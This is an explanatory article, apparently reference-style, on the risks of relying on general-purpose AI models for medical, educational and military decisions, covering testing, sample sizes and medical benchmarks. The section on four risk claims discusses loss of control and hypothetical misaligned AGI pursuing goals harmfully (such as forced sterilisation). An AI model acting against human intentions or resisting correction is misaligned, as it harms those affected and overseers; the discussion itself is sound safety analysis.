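# Risks of using one general-purpose AI system for medical, educational and military decisions

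## General and narrow AI, and the fear of one system deciding in three fields

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text, images or other data and can attempt a wide range of tasks, from summarising a letter to writing software. Suppliers now offer the same few models to hospitals, schools and armed forces. All three make consequential decisions, meaning decisions that materially change a person's health, education, liberty or life, such as which treatment a patient gets, what grade a pupil receives or whether a vehicle is a target. The alternative is a narrow system, built and tested for one defined task. Researchers in medicine, defence and computer science have described dangers in relying on general models for consequential decisions, usually focusing on one field. Critics reply that the technologies being grouped together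 have little in common.

### The terms

The usual definitions come from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). A narrow system performs one specific task, such as playing chess, or a few very similar ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that follows the same definitions, gives self-driving cars as another example.

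A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, either as built or after a developer adapts it. One example is GPT-5, which processes text, images and audio. A general-purpose system is a finished product that combines one or more such models with other parts. In ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

Developers have two common ways of adapting a general model to a single job. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as radiological images. A wrapper leaves the model unchanged and surrounds it with instructions, filters and an interface that present it as a tool for one task. A school's marking assistant could be a wrapper that shows the teacher a box for the essay and a box for the grade, and sends the essay to a general model with directions on how to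 mark it.

Neither step makes the result narrow under the definitions in the 2025 edition. A model that a developer has adapted to a smaller set of tasks still counts as general-purpose, and so does any system containing such a model. Relins and Birks (2026) give a reason for classifying products this way in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about British policing. They argue that open-ended output, learned bias and fluent but unreliable explanations are properties of the model and remain in every product that uses it, including bespoke tools that look purpose-built. A buyer therefore cannot tell what kind of model a product uses from the screen, or from the supplier's declared intended purpose, on which regulators base their duties. The definition leaves open the engineering question of whether enough restriction could make a general model as safe as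 a narrow one.

Other writers define the terms differently. *The myth of the monolith*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution (Kerry and Mishra, 2025), calls Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold narrow, whereas both editions of the international report class AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks within biology. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) calls even today's text-generating systems narrow and reserves "general" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed definition that usually means a future system able to equal or surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. A warning about "general AI" may therefore concern either a product already on sale or a system that nobody has built, and evidence for one kind of warning does not support the other.

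### Advising, deciding and acting

The harm a wrong output does depends on how it is used. A system advises when a person weighs its output before deciding, which is called decision support. It decides when its output takes effect without anyone weighing it. It acts when it also carries out the next steps, such as ordering the drug or sending the rejection letter. AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human oversight, belong in this last group. Bengio and colleagues consider them riskier because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does damage.

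In *Help Wanted*, Carol Kuntz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes a soldier behind a bush using an algorithm that helps him target an enemy tank. Officially, the algorithm only advises. But Kuntz also warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow a complicated quantitative process, which is strongest when people are under pressure and short of time. If the soldier fires whenever the screen turns red, the algorithm is in effect making the decision. The same can happen with a doctor who has a full waiting room or a teacher who has two hundred scripts to mark. Keeping a "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out, helps only to the extent that the person actually reviews each action.

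### What the three fields share today

No single installation runs hospitals, schools and armies. A hospital's system and a school's system normally have different instructions, data and permissions, and a command given to one does not reach the other. They may, however, use the same underlying model. According to the 2026 edition, a small number of models, most of them from the United States and China, are used in applications across healthcare, finance, education and other domains, and affect billions of users. That list does not mention armed forces, and the 2025 edition put military applications outside its scope. Evidence of military use has to come from other sources, such as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, which gives its staff access to commercial models.

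General-purpose AI is attractive mostly because of its cost. A narrow system needs good labelled data, an established method and specialist engineers, so organisations built few of them. With a general model, Relins and Birks observe, each new application costs about as much as writing a prompt, and the model that drafts an email can also summarise a witness statement or sort child-protection referrals by urgency. They cite a British government review that put the unrealised savings from fully digitising public services, with AI-driven automation as a central part, at over £45 billion a year. That estimate covers far more than general-purpose AI, but it explains the political interest. An institution with no specialist and no budget for a purpose-built tool may, in practice, have to use a general model or go without.

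### Four separate claims

The fear of "one system deciding everything" combines at least four claims. They involve different mechanisms, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim most relevant to purchasing comes from Relins and Birks, who argue that nobody can properly test a system without a defined task. They start from how engineers make narrow systems. The developer fixes the task in advance, collects examples labelled with the right answers, and trains the model to reduce the measured difference between its output and those answers. This process produces an error rate with almost no extra work, and auditors can break it down by age, sex or ethnicity. General models produce summaries, arguments and judgements, which have no settled standard of correctness. A risk assessment in which every sentence is accurate can still mislead by omitting the one fact that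 mattered. Bengio and colleagues add that people testing a model before release cannot foresee every way it will be used.

This argument is weaker when a general model's answers are easy to check. If the model must answer yes or no to whether a wrist X-ray shows a fracture, anyone can count its mistakes. The objection therefore applies most strongly where the output is free text or the task keeps changing. Narrow systems have limits too, since their test results hold only within an operating domain, the stated conditions under which someone has shown the system to work. Kuntz imagines a highly accurate detector of enemy tanks, trained on Russian vehicles, that becomes dangerous when a coalition partner uses Russian tanks.

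In a clinic, a single error that testing missed injures one patient. Poor testing leads to catastrophe only if the first serious error is very large and irreversible, as it might be in a confrontation between armed states, or if the system repeats a smaller error across a great many cases before anybody measures it.

That second route leads to the claim about correlated failure, in which several users suffer the same error together because they depend on the same model. The 2025 edition describes a dominant model as a potential single point of failure, a part whose breakdown disrupts the whole, and warns that a bug, security flaw or bias in it could cause simultaneous failures across industries. A shared wrong judgement is harder to notice than an outage. For example, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may get the same answer because both hospitals use the same model.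 Changing supplier might not fix this because, as the 2026 edition notes, separately developed models sometimes process information in similar ways. One advantage of depending on a single model is that one repair can reach every user, though repairing a model already in service disrupts the organisations that rely on it.

A shared failure becomes catastrophic when it hits several essential services at once and they have no other way to work, because the staff who once did the job have gone or the backup runs on the same model. Nobody can currently calculate how likely this is. The 2025 edition found no established method for modelling how such failures would spread.

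Another worry is that training a model for one use can change its answers in others, because it stores what it has learned in a single set of numerical weights. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. If a school and a clinic used the same model, training it to sound warm for pupils might make its medical advice less safe.

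If a school fine-tunes its own copy of a general model, the hospital's copy does not change. For a behaviour to spread between institutions, it has to enter the shared model, either before the supplier distributes it or through a later update. If a single copy serves several purposes, a behaviour can carry over from one to another without this step. Narrow systems can have a milder version of the problem. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That failure affected only the game. With a general model, the harm would be catastrophic if a supplier sent an altered version to everyone, the usual tests did not detect the problem, and some recipients used the model where mistakes kill people.

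The last claim concerns control: a broadly capable system with wide access is harder to correct or stop. In the 2026 edition, loss of control requires three things together. The system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them against human intentions, and people must have deployed it where it can do harm. The third condition has parts of its own:

- criticality, or how important the processes are that the system touches, such as an energy grid
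- access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world, such as the internet or cloud computing
- permissions, the actions it may take, such as running code or moving money

Breadth contributes to the first condition, but the other two do not follow from it. A much more limited program with authority over a power station can do far more damage than a general model behind a customer-service chat. The 2022 article *Trust and Cooperation* argues that the existential threat comes from power rather than intelligence, so a system well below human ability becomes a threat once people put it in charge of something dangerous enough. If that is right, a system's permissions deserve at least as much scrutiny as its generality. On this view, the step from local harm to catastrophe is short, because it requires only that the system hold critical access when people find they can no longer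 withdraw it.

### Who holds the concern, and who disputes it

The concern in public health is mainly about AGI. Armitage divides the threat into misuse and misalignment. Misuse includes attacks that alter health records or disable patient monitors, disinformation that turns people against vaccination, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Misalignment means a system pursues a goal in ways its makers did not intend. His examples are an AGI that improves maternal health by forced sterilisation, or controls infection by quarantining everyone. He wants health professionals to organise against the threat, as physicians did against nuclear war. Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, also cites existential risk as a reason for the global-health community to take part in AI development.

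These arguments concern what could happen, and Armitage presents no new data. They support the claim about control but give little help in deciding whether a hospital should buy a particular chatbot this year. His clearest example of harm that has already happened, however, involves a narrow system, a commercial prediction algorithm affecting over 200 million people in the United States. Its defined task was the wrong one, because it used healthcare spending as its measure of medical need and so underestimated how many Black patients needed extra help.

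The military concern is more immediate. Kuntz argues that generative AI, the kind that composes new content, should not make final targeting and firing decisions, because it produces random errors, or "hallucinations", along with useful answers. She allows that her view could change if developers learn to manage those errors much better. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, lists three proposed routes from AI to global catastrophe: more powerful warfare and military escalation, the acceleration of other hazardous sciences, and the loss of control of an AGI. The military route does not strictly require a general system, since armed forces already use narrow AI in weapons.

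The international report shares the concern, with qualifications. It treats shared dependence and the limits of testing as present problems, but records disagreement about loss of control. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others dismiss the risk because they expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Using evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that the systems of the time could not cause loss of control. Relins and Birks take a stronger position on testing. They call for a pause on operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until adequate evidence exists, and expect the same problems in other public services.

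Part of the dispute is about how fast AI will spread. Two Princeton computer scientists, whose article Kuntz discusses, regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity. They expect it to meet friction in workplaces and schools and take decades to spread, which gives institutions time to choose. Kuntz writes that CSIS's own work on AI and war strongly aligns with this view, but she still wants generative AI kept out of decisions to fire weapons. Evidently, someone can doubt that an upheaval is approaching and still support strict limits on particular uses.

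Kerry and Mishra argue against treating AI as one thing. They used a public collection of results covering more than 20,000 tasks to map the field, and language models are only one region of that map. They point out that most systems in medical imaging and autonomous driving are specialised. A program for spatial reasoning or protein folding carries different risks from one that generates text, and needs different tests. They quote the internet scholar Milton Mueller, who says AI is "not a single technology", and add that bias, misinformation and security problems had already appeared in earlier digital systems. Meta, Google and Amazon are donors to Brookings, which states that donations do not influence its authors' findings.

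The objection is sound against anyone who blames "AI" for a chatbot's mistakes, and it is a good reason to judge each use separately. It is weaker against the four claims, which are specifically about general-purpose models. Kerry and Mishra also report surveys showing that generative tools are rapidly taking over functions that specialised systems used to perform, including medical imaging and fraud detection, and becoming the main interface through which businesses reach other AI. This counts against their own account, though they maintain that specialised systems still do the work behind that interface. A hospital can test the specialised part separately where it remains, but if a general model has replaced it, the hospital has a different product to assess, possibly under the same name.

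## Defining the decision and testing a system against it

An institution should write down the decision it wants a system to help with before it looks at any product, because a tester can count mistakes only after someone has defined what a mistake is. "Help the emergency department" is too vague to test. A testable version is "State whether this wrist X-ray shows a fracture, so that staff can send home the patients who have none", because every answer is either right or wrong and a wrong one harms somebody in a foreseeable way.

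### Writing the decision down

The written statement needs five parts, which the table fills in for an invented X-ray tool.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a patient goes home without seeing a specialist |
| Permitted inputs and outputs | Two views of one wrist from the hospital's own machines; the answer is "fracture", "no fracture" or "refer to a doctor" |
| People affected | Adults with a wrist injury, including older patients with brittle bones |
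| Cost of each kind of error | After a missed fracture the bone may heal crooked; a false alarm costs an unnecessary appointment |
| Operating domain | Adults only, no plaster cast or metal plate, and a doctor on duty to take referrals |

Which system is better can depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 1,000 patients come in and 200 of them have a fracture. System A misses 2 fractures and raises 80 false alarms, while System B misses 10 and raises 20. B makes fewer mistakes, 30 against 82, and its supplier can advertise 97% accuracy against A's 92%. But if the hospital considers a missed fracture twenty times as bad as a false alarm, it should buy A, because A's mistakes add up to 120 units of harm and B's to 220.

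The idea of an operating domain comes from the safety engineering of self-driving cars, where the full term is "operational design domain". A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous in city streets or in a storm, so its makers state the conditions they designed it for. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed doing the same for general-purpose models. She considers it intractable to assess a general model as a whole because it has so many possible applications, so she asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every use.

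In Khlaaf's procedure, assessors specify the application and then list who uses the system, who is subject to it, where in the system a fault could arise, which protected characteristics such as age or race matter, and what assets are at stake. For each combination, they record a possible hazard, its trigger and its effect. One entry concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training images under-represent some groups. The trigger is its use on a patient who is not white, and the effect is that it labels a cancer benign. Assessors multiply the hazard's probability by its severity, add protective measures, and calculate again. Khlaaf calls estimating those probabilities an open problem and leaves it to others, so testers can use the procedure to decide what to look for, but it doesn't supply the error rates.

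She also separates what a system must do from what it must not cause. For example, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake or swerve sharply. Because a system can meet its specification and still do harm, the statement of the decision has to list the people affected as well as the users.

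Defining the boundary of a system's domain is difficult. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives an easy example of an input outside the domain, a cake recipe typed into an assistant for faulty internet connections, but warns that specifying the permitted inputs is often not trivial. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) still describes the task as challenging, although several regulatory frameworks now rely on it, and proposes deriving the boundary mathematically from data. The task is harder for a system with a chat box, because users can type almost any request into it.

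The permitted outputs matter just as much. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares systems by their "degrees of freedom in output", the number of values that can vary independently in the answer to one input. That number is small and fixed for a classifier, depends on the length of the source for a program that summarises by copying sentences, and cannot be stated in advance for a model that writes freely. In one of the paper's examples, a rule-based translator turns a Hungarian sentence with a gender-neutral pronoun into "he/she is a doctor", while a neural translator writes "he". Someone reading the second translation cannot see that the program added the gender. Patro and colleagues do not want to force general systems back into rigid formats, because the systems would lose much of their usefulness. That loss may still be acceptable for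 a consequential decision, since three permitted answers are easier to score than an essay.

The statement should also cover how later readers might use the output. Relins and Birks describe an incident summary, seemingly a clerical convenience, that a supervisor later uses to decide whether to escalate a concern about a child. They doubt that organisations can reliably sort uses into high and low stakes, and suggest treating all uses in policing as high-stakes.

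### What the building of a narrow tool makes measurable

Relins and Birks's preprint on policing is the fullest statement of the view that general-purpose models cannot be tested this way. It argues that building a narrow tool also produces the means of checking its accuracy, bias, explanations and accountability.

An error rate can be measured when the right answers are fixed in advance. When many police forces use face recognition for the same job, they can also learn from weaknesses found elsewhere, and a new buyer can consult existing research. Open-ended summaries lack both fixed answers and this shared evidence. Whether a summary is fit for use depends on its facts, completeness, framing and relevance, and the importance of each changes with the reader's purpose. Relins and Birks treat this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what it is meant to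 measure. They cite Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, who in 2025 tested models on programming tasks chosen because software could check the results automatically. Code that passed the checks was often still unfit for use. They also cite the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which said in 2024 that evaluations could not give confident assurance that a system was safe.

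Bias in a narrow tool appears as a difference in error rates between groups, and developers can look for its source in the training data. In free text, bias may lie in the choice of words. A model might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and the same behaviour in another as "distressed", and counting wrong answers would not reveal this. Someone has to read the outputs closely, which may be impractical when there are thousands. Direct questioning can also miss bias. In 2025 experiments discussed in the preprint, Bai and colleagues found that models which passed standard bias tests still associated race with criminality and weapons, and that these associations measurably affected later decisions.

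The preprint's most persuasive argument is about explaining a system's results. Developers of a narrow tool can vary one input at a time to see what changes the result, or choose a design that people can read directly. A general model can write out reasons for anything it produces, but experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 showed that these reasons often omit what determined the answer. A buyer who uses the model through a supplier's servers cannot examine its internals to check. Still, the advantage of narrow systems is smaller than this comparison suggests, because many of them are also opaque neural networks, and Relins and Birks claim only partial transparency for them.

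Accountability depends on knowing where the machine's contribution stopped. This is clear with a risk score, but less so with several paragraphs of fluent analysis that read like a colleague's memo. Fluency is also a poor guide to reliability. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Relins and Birks doubt that human reviewers can catch the resulting errors.

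All four comparisons rest on the claim that developers of a narrow tool must define the task, inspect the data and study the errors before they have a working product, whereas adopters of a general model have one on the first day and can skip every safety question. Relins and Birks argue that calling in experts does not solve this, because the experts would have no agreed criteria, no established method and little experience to draw on. The argument is convincing about incentives, but it does not show that a buyer who wants to do the safety work cannot do it, and the amount of work can be calculated.

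### How many cases a test needs

If a tester runs a system on *n* independent cases that represent its operating domain and finds no errors, the true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. This value is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because at any higher rate the tester would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time.

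To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 4,750 cases. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error, so a sensible tester plans for a larger sample from the start.

If the institution wants the same assurance for each of five groups of patients, it needs 3,000 cases from each, or 15,000 in total. Random sampling may not supply them, because it would take 150,000 patients to yield 3,000 from a group that makes up 2% of patients. The tester has to seek out members of such a group. To measure missed fractures, the tester also has to count the cases with fractures separately, because the system can't miss a fracture in an X-ray of a healthy wrist.

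If the hospital wants one general system to do twenty tasks across five groups, it has 100 combinations to test, and testing each separately takes 300,000 cases in total. Even then, if every combination had an error rate exactly at the limit, about five would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 100 together, the hospital needs roughly 7,600 error-free cases for each, or 760,000 in total.

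Testing twenty narrow tools would also take 300,000 cases, so narrow systems do not inherently need less testing. Where errors do little harm, the institution can accept an error rate of 1 in 100 and test each combination on 300 cases. A hospital that wants a twenty-first narrow tool must find or build one, and someone normally tests it in the process. With a general system, however, a member of staff can start a new task by typing a request, before anyone has tested the system on it.

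### Pooling results, and what happens after an update

Combining results across tasks or groups reduces the amount of testing needed, sometimes legitimately. If the tester spreads 3,000 cases evenly over the 100 combinations and finds no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the average error rate for that mixture is below 1 in 1,000. But that is only 30 cases per combination. A combination with a 10% error rate would still have about a 4% chance of showing no errors in its 30 cases, and the average would be of no use to the people in it.

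Whether to pool test results depends on what the institution wants to know. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) distinguishes one result for a stated mixture of conditions from separate guarantees for each condition, which an auditor can inspect and reweight if the mixture changes. A ministry estimating the total number of errors across a country can use a single pooled figure, but a hospital deciding whether to use the system on elderly patients needs the figure for elderly patients. Full pooling is reasonable when the cases involve the same question under the same conditions and the tester has grounds to expect the same causes of error, as with images of left and right wrists from one machine. Marking essays and reading X-rays do not meet these criteria, even if the same model does both.

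Partial pooling lies between these extremes. The statistician estimates each group mainly from its own results but pulls the estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where cases are few. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this for language models because it gives steadier estimates than pooling everything or nothing. In a small simulation, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compared two models on three question-answering tasks, one with few questions. A standard interval for the difference between the models, −0.059 to 0.0097, included zero and so did not show a difference that really existed. A partially pooled model reduced the noise from the small task by using assumptions about likely performance. Relying on such assumptions is a drawback when the system really does fail a small group, because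 partial pooling then pulls that group's estimate towards the other groups' better results.

Another approach combines answers that people have checked with cheaper automatic scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) makes this more efficient by using similarities between tasks. Its results remain valid even if the tasks turn out to be dissimilar, so it is a safer way to reduce human checking when nobody knows whether the tasks are alike.

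Repeating the same cases improves an estimate less than adding new ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analysed 20 tasks with 20 runs of each. The success rate was 48% however the runs were counted, but the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate may be off, was 2.5 percentage points when all 400 runs were treated as independent and 7.3 when the analysis accounted for there being only 20 tasks. Similarly, a supplier that runs a model 100 times on each of 30 X-rays has tested it on at most 30 patients, not 3,000.

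A tester also cannot simply add results from an old version of a model to results from a new one. Relins and Birks hold that approval of one version "says nothing about its successors", because any change in training can alter behaviour. That is slightly too strong, since testers can use earlier failures to decide where to look. But those failures do not put an upper bound on the new version's error rate, and the institution relied on such a bound when it approved the system.

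Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, gave 4,000 police narratives to the same small model with two sets of instructions. The model labelled 27% of the narratives positive for alcohol dependence when given definitions written for human readers, and 0.5% when given instructions the researchers had refined for it. Operators can respond to any update by running the old and new versions on a reserved set of cases, examining every answer that changed, and repeating the full test if the changes involve serious errors. A retrained narrow tool needs the same checks, but its owner may be able to choose when to retrain it, while an organisation using a supplier's general model may have to follow the supplier's timetable.

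### A general-purpose model on one fixed task

If the system must return one of three labels, a tester can count its errors by type and by group, regardless of how the model was built or what else it could have done. Some of the best evidence that this works comes from Relins and Birks themselves.

In the study with Lloyd, the researchers asked whether notes by Boston police officers showed signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. Two people labelled 500 notes independently, the research team settled their disagreements, and three general-purpose models labelled the same notes ten times each. When OpenAI's GPT-4o returned "negative" all ten times, the human label was also negative in 98.9% to 100% of cases, depending on the indicator. The model's most common error was calling a note inconclusive when people saw no evidence.

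The researchers also measured bias by producing 15 versions of each of 100 notes, changing only the subject's stated race and sex. Most changes made little difference, and the largest effect was a 5.4 percentage point shift in the probability of a flag. The experiment was possible because the output was a label. It tested only stated race and sex, so it would miss bias triggered by dialect or neighbourhood.

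In a later study, *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) applied the same idea to 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. The data could not leave a secure computer, so they fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on 10,000 examples that a larger model had labelled. They split long logs into segments and ran each segment five times for each indicator, which produced 77,000 classifications. One reviewer then checked 250 segments.

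When the model labelled a log as containing nothing relevant, the reviewer agreed more than 96% of the time on every indicator. Its positive labels varied in accuracy. All 57 "strong evidence" labels for mental ill health were correct, but only 16 of the 34 for substance misuse were. The model counted hotel stays as homelessness and hospital visits as mental illness. Repeated runs on the same text often disagreed. The researchers used the reviewer's corrections to adjust the totals, which changed the totals substantially.

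| Indicator | Incidents flagged by the model | After correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4–26.7%) |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% (6.3–10.3%) |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% (3.7–6.5%) |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% (2.1–4.0%) |

Relins and Birks conclude that the corrected totals are defensible but that nobody should use the individual labels to prioritise cases. The correction applies to averages and cannot identify which labels are wrong.

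This looks like a successful test because it showed that the system was unsuitable for one use and acceptable with corrections for another, and it measured the difference. The claim that accuracy cannot be measured therefore holds for open-ended output, but not once an institution has fixed the output and can agree on the right answers. The study does support the warning about cost. Even after the researchers had combined five runs of each segment, the uncorrected labels more than doubled the apparent rate of substance misuse, and finding the error required a human reviewer.

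Its own evidence is limited. By the 3/*n* rule, finding 57 correct labels out of 57 shows only that the error rate for such labels is probably below about 5%. The two Boston labellers also disagreed on 10% to 24% of notes, depending on the indicator, and nobody can demonstrate an error rate of 1 in 1,000 against answers that uncertain. A narrow classifier trained on the same labels would have the same problem. Both studies used models well behind those on sale in late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to newer models, though the same method can be used to test them.

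Fixing the task leaves some problems unsolved. The Boston models wrote short notes quoting the evidence for each label, which helped the researchers trace mistakes, but the researchers cautioned that the notes might not show how the model had reached its answer. The test also covers only four labels. The same model would offer an officer advice on whether to make an arrest, and neither study contains any evidence about that. Approval therefore covers only the tested task, however narrowly the product is packaged, and something other than the test has to keep users within that task.

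### Preferring a narrow tool, and pausing until there is evidence

Among the four recommendations in their preprint, Relins and Birks want official guidance to state which of its provisions apply to narrow AI and which to general-purpose AI. They also recommend "technological parsimony", meaning that an organisation should choose a narrow tool if it can address the problem and the data, method and expertise to build it are available. They expect that in many cases a narrow tool will not be viable, because the training data do not exist, the task is too new or the cost is prohibitive. The organisation should then record why it needs a general model. Their own British study was such a case, since they judged conventional text-analysis methods too inflexible to interpret police logs.

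The rule is a sensible starting presumption because a fixed task and a body of earlier findings are useful. But satisfying it is weak evidence that a system makes fewer harmful errors. The healthcare-spending algorithm that Armitage describes, for example, was narrow and would have satisfied the rule. An organisation choosing between a narrow and a general-purpose system should test both on the same cases, weight each kind of error the same way for both, and use the presumption only if the results are close.

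The pause they call for in policing would last until researchers have methods and findings for the particular tasks. Their remaining recommendation is an independent body to decide when the evidence is sufficient. It would publish its methods, require fresh evaluation when a model changed, and have the power to suspend approval. The reason for stopping first is that withdrawal is difficult once an organisation has spent its money, its staff depend on the tool and its leaders have promised savings. New uses are also so easy to add that evaluators who start late never catch up.

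A pause also leaves existing practice in place, and that practice may be unmeasured too. In the British logs, staff had flagged 358 incidents for mental health, and the model found no supporting evidence in 121 of them. It found strong evidence in 220 incidents without a flag. Relins and Birks suggest that some flags may draw on information outside the log, but they consider the flags too unreliable to serve as a standard. A fair comparison applies the same test to the new system and to what staff do now.

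The evidence better supports pausing individual tasks than pausing the whole technology. A police force could use a corrected classifier to estimate demand for mental-health services without using the same model for decisions about individual callers. Relins and Birks come close to this position when they ask for evidence as a precondition of "specific use cases". Under such a rule, how results are checked would matter more than how the product is labelled, and the supplier or the institution would have to produce the evidence before anyone relied on the answer.

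### Signs of a poor test

Exam scores are the most common substitute for that evidence. A system that passes a professional exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, which usually supply the relevant facts and have an agreed answer. People who pass have also shown other abilities by then, such as noticing that a fact is missing and asking for it, but nobody can assume that a model with the same score has those abilities.

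*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that most researchers report benchmark results (scores on a standard set of test questions) as though the score were the capability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that about half of the articles discussed whether the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and that nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. The review concentrated on academic work and may have missed benchmarks that companies or specialist fields produced. Benchmarks can help an institution decide which systems to test properly, but they cannot replace that test, because the benchmark's designers choose the questions and the errors that matter are those a system makes on the institution's own cases.

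Other faults are easier to spot in a supplier's report:

- It gives one accuracy figure, with no separate counts for each kind of error or for the groups affected.
- The test cases come from another country, a different kind of institution or a set of tidy examples written for the purpose.
- The score comes from a majority vote over several runs, but the product runs once. In the British study the model's reliability at ruling logs out depended on combining runs.
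- The supplier tested a different version of the model, or used different instructions.
- The "correct" answers come from another AI model or from administrative records that nobody checked.

A buyer can ask about all of these without knowing how the model works. The most revealing thing to ask for is a list of the cases the system got wrong. A supplier who has tested the product on the buyer's task will have one, and the buyer can use it to check whether the remaining errors are seriously harmful.

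## Judging a general system for medical decisions

"Medical advice" covers at least four decisions: how soon and where a person needs care (triage), what condition they have (diagnosis), how to treat it, and how much of a drug they should take and how often (dosing). Mistakes in these decisions differ in how much harm they do and how quickly. Sending someone with a cold to an emergency department wastes an evening, while keeping someone with a bleeding brain at home may kill them. Doctors can often correct a wrong diagnosis when the next test result arrives, but a tenfold overdose may do its harm within the hour.

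Good results with clinicians are weak evidence of how well the same system will work for the public. A clinician can examine the patient, order a test and notice when an answer looks odd. A patient at home has to supply all the facts without knowing which ones matter, and then judge the answer alone.

### General models against medically specialised ones

A hospital that wants a language model can choose a general one, such as GPT or Claude, or one trained further on medical text, such as Google's MedGemma. The best general models usually do better at medicine than the specialized ones, largely because they are bigger and newer.

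*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison, tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical questions. On the 19 sets with checkable answers, general models from commercial laboratories took the first five places. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with a win rate of 0.66, which summarises how a model did against the others across all the tests. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth with 0.60. On open-ended questions, which other language models marked, Baichuan M3 came third, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1.

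Medical training usually improves a model, but by less than the gap between an average model and a leading one. Its effect can be measured by comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from. The smallest MedGemma scored 0.378, against 0.321 for its base model, and the larger version scored 0.502, against 0.461. Baichuan M3 did slightly worse than its base model on the checkable questions (0.598 against 0.603) and better on the open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516).

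Other comparisons fit this pattern. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test of 95 models on clinical text, found that most medical versions did worse than their general counterparts. The researchers attributed this partly to outdated parent models and partly to training on journal articles instead of patient records. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models failed to beat several general ones, with MedGemma the exception. The paper cautions against concluding that medical training does not work, because the models also differed in age and size.

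These results are all exam scores. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, even leading models changed some of their answers, which a doctor who knew the answers would not do.

*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the decisions. It compares 15 models on 5,188 questions made from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. The table shows the two strongest general models beside MedGemma, the best of the medical models in a preliminary round.

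| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 88.2 | 89.9 | 79.4 |
| Treatment | 88.0 | 88.4 | 84.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 87.1 | 89.2 | 87.4 |
| Naming the specific disorders: F1 score | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Naming the specific disorders: exactly right | 45% | 33% | 45% |
| Average over all tasks | 84.5 | 83.7 | 78.5 |

MedGemma's best result was in assigning cases to specific disorders from a fixed list. It had a clear lead in F1 score, which accounts for both missed labels and wrongly added ones. But under a stricter measure, which counts a case as correct only if every label is right, MedGemma tied with GPT-5, and both got more than half of the cases at least partly wrong.

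The figures for diagnosis and treatment warrant caution despite their apparent precision. Llama 3, which was also one of the language models tested, scored the answers by how closely they resembled the textbook's. No panel of psychiatrists checked the scores. An answer that matched the textbook except for a missing warning about suicide could still score well. The cases were also mostly straightforward ones involving adult outpatients.

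### Medical images

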